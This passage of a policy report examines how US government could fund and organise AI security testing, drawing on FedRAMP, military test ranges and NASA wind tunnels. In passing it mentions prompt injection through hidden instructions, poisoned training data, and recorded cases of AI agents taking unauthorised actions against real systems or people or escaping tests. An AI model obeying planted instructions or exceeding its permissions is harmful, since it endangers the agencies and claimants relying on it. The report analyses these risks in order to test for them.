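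Four companies told GAO that agencies wanted to use their services but did not want to take on the cost of sponsoring them. Five of the six agencies that GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor. Another trade group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

In the example, the nine later users could each pay the sponsor $34,000 to even out the cost, but an agency has little reason to pay for a review it can already read. Funding the first review from a central budget avoids this problem. The same reasoning applies to red-teaming a model that many agencies will use, because the agency that tests it first pays for results that help the others.

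### What GAO found on use, cost and compliance

Agencies reused reviews. The 24 large agencies that GAO tracks were using 390 FedRAMP authorisations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). By April 2023 they were using 1,478. FedRAMP had authorised 300 services by then, so on average about five large agencies used each one. Use was uneven, with six agencies using at least 100 authorisations each and 13 using fewer than 50.

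Nobody knows how much money this saved. OMB collected agencies' total spending on cloud security but did not ask them to separate the cost of sponsoring a service. GAO recommended in 2024 that OMB tell agencies how to track that cost consistently.

OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP but did not adequately check whether they did. In the 2019 report, 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use it, and one had 90 cloud services outside the programme. In early fiscal 2023, nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, still reported using unauthorised services. Officials at Veterans Affairs and the Treasury said some services met special needs or were already in use before FedRAMP existed.

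Agencies have also neglected continuous monitoring of their cloud systems, which is work they cannot share with one another. In June 2026 GAO recommended that the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully carry out this monitoring, including reviewing providers' reports and collecting and checking logs (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). Veterans Affairs had paid to sponsor 27 services, so an agency that funds a first review will not necessarily keep monitoring the service afterwards.

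### How the reforms changed the division of work

Congress put FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The statute made GSA responsible for speeding up authorisations and OMB for overseeing the programme. It also replaced the joint board with a FedRAMP Board, which sets requirements and helps speed up the process. According to *OMB Establishes FedRAMP Board* (Edwards, 2024), OMB chose seven members from GSA, Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs, CISA, the Air Force and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

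A July 2024 White House memorandum from OMB, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, replaced the original 2011 policy. It called for a central team with enough expertise to test providers' security claims. It also called for letting providers release updates without asking FedRAMP or an agency to approve each one.

GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Companies no longer need a sponsor for this route, so the first agency no longer bears the cost of bringing a service into the programme. Companies must supply measurable evidence, called Key Security Indicators, instead of describing their safeguards in prose. FedRAMP wants software to check as much of this evidence as possible.

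| Task | Older process | FedRAMP 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Take a new service through review | Sponsor or joint board | FedRAMP |
| Supply the evidence | Company and its assessor, mostly in documents | Company and its assessor, with more automated checks |
| Handle significant changes | Company asks for approval | Company notifies its customers |
| Accept the risk of using the service | Each agency | Each agency |

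GSA now describes a narrower role for FedRAMP than the memorandum did. It told ProPublica that the programme's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memorandum, objects that people expect FedRAMP to protect their data. His objection is strong because many agencies lack the staff to judge a long technical file, and GSA's interpretation leaves each agency to find someone who can.

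### Faster approvals from a smaller team

FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog. By July it had approved 114, more than double the total for fiscal 2024, according to GSA (2025). Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports GSA's estimate that an authorisation took about five weeks, down from more than a year. The 30-day target is measured from when FedRAMP receives the finished documents, so it excludes the months a company may spend preparing them.

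FedRAMP cleared the backlog mainly through its traditional process, which produced 131 of the 144 authorisations, and not through the redesign. It moved nearly all its staff onto the queue. The board also let reviewers focus on whether agencies had the information they needed, instead of trying to eliminate all risk as before. Part of the gain in speed therefore came from making the final review less demanding.

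ProPublica found in March 2026 that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The Commerce centre could receive at most the same amount in fiscal 2026. FedRAMP can handle more products on this budget partly because companies pay for the assessments.

FedRAMP has also struggled to hire. It entered fiscal 2026 with nearly ten full-time vacancies and called recruitment its biggest risk. In July 2026 its director, Pete Waterman, wrote that federal hiring was "terribly broken" and criticised the preference given to veterans. GSA put him on leave for the remarks and reinstated him in late August, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026).

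FedRAMP hopes to certify thousands of products. At the fiscal 2025 rate, certifying another thousand would take about seven years, so FedRAMP has to automate much more of the work than it did that year.

### The Microsoft review

ProPublica's investigation of Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government data, gives the best public evidence on review quality. The Justice Department approved the service, and FedRAMP began its own review in April 2020. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 detailed technical sessions, they still didn't have what they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023.

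The review restarted in 2024 with a new team, which managed to examine only two of the many services in the package. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because government already depended on it. The authorisation came with conditions and a warning to agencies. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions.

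Agencies could use the service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. The Justice Department's approval encouraged other agencies to adopt it, and each new user made it more disruptive for FedRAMP to refuse it. An AI laboratory could face the same problem if the benefits agency gave its agent to every caseworker while the laboratory was still testing it. A small trial with fictitious claimants would leave the agency free to reject the agent.

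FedRAMP encouraged assessors to tell it privately about problems they did not want to raise in front of the clients who paid them. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately said they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its work and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA maintains that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. But assessors would not have needed a private channel if they were comfortable reporting bad news about a client. If developers pay for AI testing, government should choose the tester and receive the full report directly.

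### AI services in the new system

FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to its priority list in September, according to its public record of changes (FedRAMP (2026)). The second 20x pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. It admitted the prioritized AI services, companies that had passed the first pilot, and some providers of security compliance tools.

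In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its authorisations "certifications" and replaced the low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D. It also added Class A for new entrants, so that a company can start small and invest more as agencies show interest. The search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification under the new rules around the start of November, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B certification. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic.

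These certifications cover the cloud service that delivers the model, so a Class C certification does not prove that an agency's AI agent is secure. The certifications help an agency judge how a provider protects stored data or repairs known flaws, but they do not replace a red-team test of whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a doctor's letter.

Agencies' reuse of the reviews has also become harder to measure. FedRAMP counted 350 new approvals based on reuse in fiscal 2025, but in July 2026 it stopped publishing reuse figures on its marketplace, the website that lists approved services. In November it said that agencies were widely using the pilot products, but admitted that it lacked the data to show this.

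### Which AI test results agencies could reuse

An agency can reuse a laboratory's test result as long as the tested system has not changed. For an AI agent, the system includes the model, its instructions, its safeguards and everything connected to it.

| Test result | Could another agency reuse it? | What makes it expire |
|---|---|---|
| How often planted instructions hijack the model in a standard simulated office | Yes, to compare models | A new model version, further training or changed safeguards |
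| Whether the model reveals private text from its original training | Yes | A new model version, further training or changed safeguards |
| Whether the provider keeps customers' data apart | Yes, for the same service and settings | A change to the service or the settings |
| Whether the agent leaks an agency's own files | No, though the attacks are reusable | New data or new rules on who can see it |
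| How much damage a hijacked agent could do | No, unless the whole set-up is identical | A new tool or a wider permission |
| Whether staff notice a wrong summary | Only as a rough guide | Different staff, workload or procedures |

The effect of adding data depends on how the agency adds it. If the benefits agency lets its agent search claimants' files, the model is unchanged, and its score on the standard hijacking test is still useful for comparing it with other models. But the agency needs a new test for leaks, because the agent can now reach records the laboratory did not have. If the agency instead trains the model further on old case decisions, the model itself changes, so even the hijacking score may be wrong. Someone could also have poisoned the new training data.

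Tools and permissions mostly affect how much damage a hijacked agent can do. The agency should test a new tool, such as email, before switching it on, along with combinations such as searching the database and then emailing the results. It should also test again before widening a permission from one file to all files, even though it has added no software.

A failing result on a security test is more likely to apply at other agencies than a passing one. If a hidden instruction hijacks a model at one agency, every other agency using that model has good reason to try the same attack. If the attack doesn't work, the cause may be local, such as a filter that other agencies don't have.

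Agencies can reuse a test report only if it identifies the exact model version, its instructions, safeguards, tools and permissions, the attacks used, the number of attempts and the date. FedRAMP's marketplace already lists the separate services that each certification covers and the outside resources those services depend on. A similar public list for AI could show which model and tools a laboratory had tested, without publishing working attacks.

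Agencies would also need to agree on common tests. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says that none of the companies in the first 20x pilot wanted to reuse assessments from other schemes, such as the SOC 2 audits that private customers often request. If two laboratories measured hijacking with different attacks and numbers of attempts, an agency could not combine their scores or use them to rank models.

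FedRAMP's switch from approving changes to announcing them would only partly work for AI. It lets a developer repair a weakness without waiting months, which improves security. But when the developer replaces the model, an agency cannot learn from a notice how the new one responds to attack. A shared laboratory could rerun the standard tests once for all the model's users and develop new attacks, while each agency retests the files, tools and permissions in its own system.

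## Military test ranges and NASA wind tunnels: who pays for shared facilities

A laboratory that reruns tests for many agencies has to keep its specialists and attacks up to date even in years when few agencies order tests. US military test ranges and NASA's wind tunnels have had this problem for decades on a much larger scale, because they are expensive to keep open and demand depends on how many weapons and aircraft are in development. Both systems made users pay more of the fixed costs, then had to protect facilities that had too few users to pay for them.

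### How full-cost pricing can drive users away

Suppose an AI laboratory has fixed costs of $12 million a year and each test adds $50,000. Under full-cost pricing, with n tests a year, the price of a test is

12,000,000 / n + 50,000

| Tests in the year | Price per test | Agencies' total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | $150,000 | $18 million |
| 80 | $200,000 | $16 million |
| 48 | $300,000 | $14.4 million |

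The price per test doubles when demand falls from 120 tests to 48, although the laboratory is no more expensive to run. Total spending falls much less than demand, because agencies have to cover the $12 million in fixed costs however few tests they buy. If they have a fixed sum B for testing, the laboratory breaks even at (B − 12,000,000) / 50,000 tests. Cutting that sum by 11 percent, from $18 million to $16 million, therefore reduces the number of tests by a third, and cutting it by 20 percent reduces the number by 60 percent.

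The decline takes several years. At the old price of $150,000, $16 million buys about 107 tests. The laboratory must then spread its fixed costs over fewer tests, so it raises the price to $162,500, and agencies can afford only 98. Orders keep falling, by less each time, until they reach 80. The decline stops there because agencies in this example spend the same sum whatever the price. If higher prices also persuade some agencies to give up testing, the decline can continue until the laboratory closes.

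Setting prices in advance doesn't solve the problem. The Defense Department's working capital funds set prices before the year starts and recover any loss from customers later. If the laboratory charged $150,000 per test and sold only 80 tests, it would lose $4 million. Recovering that loss from 80 tests the following year would add $50,000 to each, so the price would rise to $250,000 instead of $200,000.

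An agency that switches to a private firm, like one that sets up its own laboratory, can save itself money but cost government more. Warren, Krull and colleagues (2020) make this argument about the US Army's laboratories and test ranges in a RAND study, *Assessment of Alternative Funding Models for Activities in RDECOM and ATEC*, and call the cycle of rising prices a "death spiral".

### Why Congress stopped ranges charging for overheads

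The Defense Department protects a group of test sites, the Major Range and Test Facility Base, as national assets. In 1972 a study for the department found no common policy on funding its test sites. White Sands paid 99 percent of its costs from institutional budgets, Yuma 20 percent and Aberdeen 4 percent. The study recommended that users everywhere pay all direct costs and no overheads. Its reasoning was that some payment would keep ranges responsive, while full payment would discourage testing and charge users for capacity they did not need.

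Congress took 30 years to adopt that policy. Meanwhile, institutional budgets shrank, and ranges recovered more of their overheads from users. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees weapons testing, reported for fiscal 2001 that ranges had shifted about $2.4 billion of costs to users since fiscal 1990, 85 percent of it in the last five years. The director put the extra charge at $250 million a year by 2001. Users were collectively paying as much as in 1990 but testing less, and the director concluded that the quality of testing had suffered.

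These figures are rough, since moving 85 percent of $2.4 billion to users over five years would average about $408 million a year, well above $250 million. The passage that Warren and colleagues quote also doesn't include the number of tests in either year. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, which would have reduced testing at any price, and the director's office had a professional interest in more testing. But the explanation is plausible, because a programme manager who skips a test keeps the money, while the soldiers who later use the weapon bear the risk.

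The Pentagon's comptroller took the opposite view in 2000 and recommended moving all research and test facilities to working capital funds. Customers could then compare prices, and facilities would have to work efficiently to keep their customers. The report assumed that facilities compete, although it acknowledged that some ranges are the only ones of their kind. An AI laboratory with no rival inside government would be in a similar position, and charging full cost would do little to make it efficient.

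Congress settled the dispute in section 232 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2003 (*107th Congress Public Law 314*). It directed the Secretary of Defense to set an objective that, by fiscal 2006, the military departments and certain central accounts would fully fund the protected ranges' overheads. The act defines overheads as the costs of maintaining, operating, upgrading and modernising a facility. The objective included direct-cost pricing, under which a Defense Department user would pay no more than the costs its test adds to the overheads. Although this was only an objective, the department wrote the policy into its financial regulations, and the Army's ranges treat it as binding. Those ranges still charge overheads to customers from outside the department.

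Relieving users of overheads works only if someone else pays those costs. The act therefore created the Test Resource Management Center, which reviews the departments' proposed test budgets before the comptroller sees them and certifies whether they are adequate. The Secretary must tell Congress about any budget found inadequate and what the department will do about it. The centre must also write a ten-year plan for test facilities at least every two fiscal years. The Senate had wanted to go further and move about $254 million a year from the departments' development budgets to a central testing body.

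### What the ranges gained and what they still lack

In fiscal 2016 the Army's protected ranges spent $810 million. About half of the money came from appropriations, which covered overheads, and 45 percent came from customers, who paid direct costs. Warren and colleagues estimate that average prices would rise by more than 130 percent if customers paid nearly all costs, and by almost 200 percent under a working capital fund.

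These estimates suggest a spiral would be a serious risk, but they are rough. The Army also commissioned the study from an FFRDC that it sponsors, and the study largely endorsed the Army's existing funding arrangements.

The main weakness of the arrangement is how it funds upkeep. The ranges usually receive less overhead money than they calculate they need. When a range gets busier, its appropriation does not automatically grow, and it cannot charge military customers for the difference. Managers at Yuma said they could not see how cuts in overhead spending would affect what the range could do, so it would have been hard for them to argue against a cut.

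Redstone Test Center is a useful comparison because it belongs to the same Army command but is outside the protected group. Ranges outside the group can recover overheads from customers, which the National Academies note can be a substantial part of their funding. At Redstone, this supplied 28 percent of $190 million. Redstone has less trouble with underfunded overheads because it can raise its rates or get rid of equipment that few people use. Getting rid of equipment is risky, however, unless another range has the same equipment.

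An arrangement between the two is possible. Most of the Yuma site is in the protected group, but its work on countering improvised bombs is not, and customers have helped pay for the equipment. Warren and colleagues suggest more flexibility of this kind for heavily used facilities, where high prices are less likely to start a spiral.

Many facilities are also old. The Defense Business Board (2016), which advises the Pentagon on management, found that ageing test infrastructure was unlikely to suit new technologies such as cyber and hypersonic weapons. It said the department kept old and expensive assets for older programmes without adequately analysing the cost. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) still recommends modernising the infrastructure. Managers have less reason to give up old equipment when overhead funding does not depend on demand, though these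 reports do not show that direct-cost pricing caused the ageing.

### RAND's study of NASA's wind tunnels

Section 232 did not protect NASA's tunnels. NASA adopted full-cost recovery, so users paid an average price that included overheads. It had already cut the number of its wind tunnels and engine test facilities by a third over two decades. RAND's *Do NASA's Wind Tunnel and Propulsion Test Facilities Serve National Needs?* (2004) summarises a study of which of the 31 remaining major facilities the country still needed.

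The researchers identified what engineers need to predict about airflow for each class of vehicle, then matched the facilities to those needs in six categories, from low-speed flight to hypersonic engines. They rated each facility on its technical quality and how much it was used, and reviewed its finances separately. They concluded that computer simulation was unreliable for the complex airflows that matter most in aircraft design, and that it would take decades of further tunnel experiments before simulation could replace the tunnels.

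RAND found that 84 percent of the 31 facilities were technically competitive, but only 68 percent were well used. All three supersonic facilities, for example, were technically competitive, but only one was well used. RAND put 29 of the 31 in a "minimum set" that the country should keep. Ten facilities were not well used and only two were outside the minimum set, so at least eight were underused but still needed. Current use would therefore have been a poor guide to which facilities to keep.

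Average-cost pricing was most dangerous for these underused facilities, and RAND warned that they risked "financial collapse". Supporting them would have been fairly cheap, since the whole minimum set cost about $130 million a year to operate, less than 1 percent of NASA's budget. The country was spending at least $32 billion a year on aerospace research, development and testing. NASA also had a $128 million backlog of maintenance and repairs. RAND recommended shared funding for the facilities in most danger and a review of long-term needs before NASA closed any of them.

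Charging projects to use a wind tunnel shows how much they value it, whereas engineers can easily call a tunnel essential when someone else pays. But each project pays only for the tests it needs now, and none has a reason to pay to keep a tunnel available for an aircraft that nobody has designed yet. Building a replacement is also slow and expensive. In the 1990s, according to the National Academies, planners expected new low-speed and transonic tunnels to cost $2.55 billion and take eight years.

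### A tunnel that closed and came back

NASA closed the National Full-Scale Aerodynamics Complex at its Ames centre in California in October 2003. The complex contains the world's two largest wind tunnels, and NASA had used it earlier that year to test parachutes for two Mars rovers. SpaceNews attributes the closure to budget pressure. *Effect of the Proposed Closure of NASA's Subsonic Wind Tunnels* finds that full-cost recovery and declining use contributed, and examines the consequences for the Defense Department, which relied on NASA for low-speed testing.

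An Ames status report published by SpaceRef describes talks with headquarters about "core funding", which would have cut the price of a test and made the complex viable again. Ames kept its wind tunnel division's government workforce unchanged while it waited for a decision.

The Air Force instead rescued the complex with a 25-year lease in 2006 and planned to spend about $20 million preparing the tunnels for helicopter tests. NASA also expected to use them again, to test the parachute for its next Mars rover. In 2018 the complex was still operating as part of the Air Force's test organisation, according to Aerospace America, although an accident in 2017 had shut it down for a year.

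An AI laboratory would be harder to revive than a wind tunnel, which can stand empty for three years and still be usable. The laboratory's red team would leave for other employers within months, and its attacks would be out of date when the next agency asked for a test.

Ahead of the fiscal 2006 budget, NASA's aeronautics managers concluded that their new research programme needed very few of the agency's ground test facilities. In a planning note published by SpaceRef, they wrote that most of the large wind tunnels would probably close. They judged the tunnels by NASA's own research plans, although the military and aircraft makers also used them. The Commerce Department could make the same mistake with a shared laboratory if it funded only the tests that served its own priorities.

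By 2010 NASA had a program dedicated to preserving the wind tunnels and engine test cells it considered national assets, the Aeronautics Test Program, according to the National Research Council's *Capabilities for the Future* (2010). NASA now has a portfolio office for preserving and improving its wind tunnels. Under a NASA regulation in force in 2008, companies had to pay all the direct and indirect costs of tests for their own projects.

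These changes fit the need for long-term support better than charging did. *An Update of the Nation's Long-Term Strategic Needs* (Anton, Raman and colleagues, 2009) found that the country continued to need the facilities, although their use still varied greatly from year to year. Central management did not end the financial pressure. In *Constraints on Wind Tunnel Testing Frustrate Engineers* (Godofsky, 2015), NASA engineer David Schuster called large, costly facilities a "prime target" for closure when budgets are tight.

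NASA has since combined some capabilities. A new tunnel at its Langley centre in Virginia replaces two older ones and costs less to maintain, ExecutiveGov reports.

### What happens when tests are too cheap

The Army's Fast Burst Reactor at White Sands exposes equipment to bursts of radiation. In fiscal 2017 its direct costs were about $450,000 and its overheads were about $7 million, mostly for guards, so customers who pay only direct costs cover about 6 percent of the total.

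The Department of Energy has closed or cut back similar reactors at its own laboratories and become a major customer of the Army's. Warren and colleagues think the price difference is the most likely reason, because the department had to pay the full cost of its own reactors. One shared reactor may well be cheaper for the country than several. But the Army now pays for security that other users need, and upcoming Air Force and Navy programmes are creating demand for more capacity than the Army itself needs.

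At a busy AI laboratory, low prices would first produce a queue. Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example charges the direct cost of $50,000 per test and can run 120 tests a year, but agencies request 200 a year. After two years, 160 requests will be waiting, and an agency that joins the queue then will wait 16 months.

The laboratory also learns less about what its users value. One agency may want to test an agent that can send payments, while another wants a report on a meeting-notes tool. If each pays $50,000, the price doesn't show which test matters more. At $150,000, the agency with the meeting-notes tool might withdraw and free its testing slot.

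Warren and colleagues argue that when a facility is full, each test prevents someone else's, so a higher price helps give places to the customers who value them most. This argument is weaker for security tests. A large department can afford $150,000 for a trivial test more easily than a small agency can for an important one. The people who suffer from a leak are usually claimants, whose losses do not appear in the agency's testing budget. The laboratory would do better to rank requests by the harm a failure could cause and use a modest charge to discourage frivolous ones.

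Free tests create other problems. Customers who pay nothing cannot buy overtime or extra contractors when they need a result quickly, and the facility has to predict their needs more than a year ahead to get enough money. Customers can also cancel without penalty. The Army's ranges may charge for a cancelled or delayed test, and some managers fear that customers would cancel more often if testing were free. An AI laboratory could offer free tests but still charge an agency whose agent is not ready on the agreed day.

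### Five ways to charge agencies

Besides a direct appropriation, full-cost pricing and direct-cost pricing, government could use subscriptions or prepaid test allowances. With a subscription, an agency pays a fixed yearly fee however many tests it orders. With a prepaid test allowance, it gets a set number of prepaid tests and pays for any more. Here, a central funder buys the allowances, although agencies could buy their own.

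Suppose the laboratory runs 120 tests a year at a total cost of $18 million. Two large agencies need 40 tests each, and eight small ones need five each.

| Method | Each large agency pays | Each small agency pays | Central funder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appropriation | $0 | $0 | $18 million |
| Full-cost pricing | $6 million | $750,000 | $0 |
| Direct-cost pricing | $2 million | $250,000 | $12 million |
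| Equal subscriptions | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Five prepaid tests each, then direct-cost pricing | $1.75 million | $0 | $14.5 million |

The total is the same in every row, but the methods would affect the laboratory and its users differently.

| Method | Stability of income | Effect on demand | Independence from tested agencies | Fairness to small agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appropriation | Good until Congress cuts or delays it | Too many requests | Strong | Good, if large agencies do not fill the queue |
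| Full-cost pricing | Poor | Too few tests, with a risk of a spiral | Weak | Poor when budgets are small |
| Direct-cost pricing | Good for fixed costs, if Congress funds them | Some restraint, but queues are possible | Fairly strong | Better, though some may still skip tests |
| Subscriptions | Good until renewal | Too many requests from members | Weak if a large member can leave | Poor with equal fees, better with fees based on size |
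| Prepaid allowances | Good, if Congress funds them | Restraint only beyond the allowance | Fairly strong | Good |

Full-cost pricing is worst for independence because a laboratory that depends on fees has a reason to please its customers. An agency that dislikes a harsh report can take its next test, and its share of the fixed costs, to a more lenient laboratory. In a related warning, Navy officials told Warren and colleagues that facilities that have to earn their income may neglect the Navy customers who have nowhere else to go and pursue outside customers who have other options. A central appropriation reduces this pressure from customers but gives the parent department and Congress more influence.

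With equal subscriptions, small agencies would pay $360,000 per test and large ones $45,000. If three small agencies left, the laboratory would run 105 tests at a total cost of $17.25 million, and each of the seven remaining members would pay about $2.5 million. The price spiral would then return as a rising yearly fee. Basing fees on size would stop small agencies from subsidising large ones, but would leave the laboratory dependent on its two largest members. Compulsory membership would prevent a spiral, but would remove one of the few ways members can object to poor service.

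Prepaid allowances suit small agencies best. An allowance of five tests would let the benefits agency check its AI agent before deployment and after each of four updates, without finding money each time. A large agency would still pay for most of its tests, so it would have some reason to choose them carefully. Agencies might hoard their tests and order them all in September, so the laboratory could reassign any not booked by the middle of the year.

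The drawback is that the central funder pays $14.5 million, more than under direct-cost pricing, and the laboratory would suffer if Congress cut that money. The military ranges show that underfunding can persist even when who should pay is set in law. The funding rule for an AI laboratory should therefore count developing new attacks as an overhead, as section 232 does with upgrading and modernising. An outside body could also certify the budget each year, as the Test Resource Management Center does, and tell Congress the size of any shortfall, although it could not make Congress pay.

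## How the cases compare on central control, funding and hand-over

In most of the eight cases, a central body tests or buys the product, and the organisation that will use it decides whether to deploy it. The cases differ more in who pays and in what users learn to do for themselves.

| Case | Who is served | Who pays | What is tested | Who decides on deployment | What passes to agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
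| 2022 testbed proposal | Agencies that buy AI for public services | Not specified | Each model, in light of its use | Not specified, presumably the agency | Report card and monitoring advice |
| Commerce centre | Developers, security agencies and GSA's AI platform | Congress, plus a partly repayable award | Mainly models | Developer for release, agency for use | Some results, guidelines and checklists |
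| NSA-led testing | National security officials and developers | Existing budgets | Models' hacking ability | Developer in law, under government pressure | Little, unless CISA passes on advice |
| MITRE and Oak Ridge | Sponsors and other customers | Probably sponsors and customers | Models and deployed systems | Agency or vendor | Reports, and more if the contract requires it |
| Britain's institute and Police.AI | Whole government, and 43 police forces | Central government, then forces for running costs | Models, and tools for police work | Developer for release, chief officer for use | Free test software, advice and running costs |
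| Federal network monitoring | Civilian agencies | CISA first, then large agencies | Devices and software, not AI | Agency | Tools, upkeep and most of the cost |
| FedRAMP | Agencies and cloud companies | Companies, GSA and each agency | Cloud services | Agency | Reusable evidence and monitoring duties |
| Test ranges and wind tunnels | Military programmes, NASA and aircraft makers | Congress and users, in varying shares | Weapons and aircraft | The user | Test data only |

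Only the network monitoring programme had a fixed schedule for moving costs to agencies. No case has yet moved AI security testing from a centre to an agency, so anyone planning a hand-over has to work from experience with scanners, cloud reviews and test ranges.

The largest AI testing bodies also do little system testing for civilian agencies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the Commerce centre, none of which is testing the systems that agencies deploy.

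### What a centre does well

Experts are scarce throughout government. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) attributes this to slow hiring, low pay and jobs with little prestige. It recommends that Congress authorise the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists, and add a reserve. Executive Order 14409 directs the government's personnel office to expand the Tech Force's hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A shared centre cannot increase the supply of experts, but it can use their time more efficiently. If ten agencies each need a hardware specialist for five weeks a year, they would probably not hire any separately, but together they can keep one busy.

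Sharing fixed costs helps most with model testing, where the break-even calculation gave no financial reason for a second laboratory.

A centre also makes it easier to get access to developers, since few companies would want to negotiate terms with twenty agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies that join the NSA-led review may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. If more agencies asked such questions, more people would know the companies' secrets.

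The access testers need depends on the test. In a black-box test they see only a model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test they also examine its internal workings, and grey-box tests fall in between. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) recommend that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests for serious risks, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. They think private firms could do more of the black-box testing under public oversight. For system testing, a centre's links with developers matter less because the agency controls the files, tools and permissions.

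The remaining advantage of central testing is that its results can be compared. The DualChem chemistry benchmark tested about 30 models on the same questions, so agencies can compare their scores, and FedScoop reports that it was meant to help them do so. Huang wanted researchers to choose the tests case by case, which suits each use better but would have made report cards hard to compare. However, agencies could run the tests themselves and still get comparable results if they followed common rules set centrally.

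### How many testers government might need

Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a public body would need to audit AI developers. They counted the people who do similar work in other US industries, then scaled those numbers by revenue to the AI industry, which was worth about $25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Staff at the public body | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
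| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies do much of the checking in nuclear power and aviation, while private auditors do most of it in accounting. Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of auditing staff if AI proves as risky and as concentrated in a few companies as the industries where public bodies are heavily involved.

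They call the figures rough, and revenue is a poor guide to workload. If AI companies doubled their prices but released the same models, the estimate would double. The estimate also covers a different job from serving agencies. It leaves out products built on the models, so testing the benefits agency's claims system would be extra work.

Their estimates for individual tests are more useful for planning a laboratory. Running automated benchmarks on one model takes one to three people about a week. Some tests of a single threat could need up to a dozen auditors. If the risks prove serious, expert red-teaming of a new model or major update could take 10 to 100 people a month. Twelve such releases a year would occupy 10 to 100 people full time.

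To include system testing, suppose, as an invented example, that two testers each spend three weeks a year on every one of the 445 high-impact uses that agencies reported. That is 2,670 weeks of work, or about 58 people working 46 weeks a year. Together with the red-teamers, government would need roughly 70 to 160 testers, not counting managers or a second round of tests after model updates. At $250,000 each, they would cost $17 million to $40 million a year, well above the Commerce centre's budget.

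### Where a centre does worse

Keeping specialists busy conflicts with the need to test quickly. A long queue built up at FedRAMP's small central office, and a simple model explains why. Suppose one team handles requests that arrive at random and vary in length. If the team is busy for a share u of its time, the average wait before a test starts is u / (1 − u) times the average length of a test. When tests take three weeks on average, agencies wait an average of 12 weeks if the team is busy 80 percent of the time, and 57 weeks if it is busy 95 percent of the time. Several teams sharing one queue would shorten the wait, but they would still need spare capacity. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of accredited outside experts and standing agreements that let government appoint them quickly.

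Political pressure on a single laboratory can affect every agency that relies on it. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the Commerce centre's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. Losing three senior people would hurt such a small centre even if nobody tried to influence its findings.

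Routine publication would make interference easier to notice. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the centre with the federal car safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. If a laboratory had to publish basic scores within 60 days of a model's release, outsiders could at least see when scores were missing.

Another danger is that a serious testing accident could close a central laboratory, which would stop testing for all its customers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Spreading the work across agencies would prevent one accident from stopping all testing, but it would also create more places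 where an agent could escape from a test, some of them with less experienced staff.

Central testers also know less about an agency's work than its staff do. They might treat a leaked postal address as a minor failure, while caseworkers at a benefits agency know that some claimants are hiding from violent partners. The testers could learn this by asking, but only if they knew there was something to ask about. This is a good reason to let agency staff define which failures matter, even when outsiders carry out the attacks.

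Agencies may also stop learning if someone else always does the testing. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to build expertise by carrying out audits, and agency staff probably learn the same way. The eight cases offer only indirect evidence, since nobody measured agency skills before and after a central service began. The risk is greater for a large department that could have built its own team but keeps sending its testing elsewhere than for an agency with five AI uses and no testers, which has little skill to lose.

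### Dean Ball's case against a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes a single government regulator for the most advanced AI. He proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His criticisms concern a body that sets binding rules, so only some apply to a laboratory that tests and advises.

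| Ball's criticism of a central regulator | Does it apply to a laboratory without regulatory power? |
|---|---|
| Companies shape the rules in their own interest | Partly, because the laboratory depends on developers for access |
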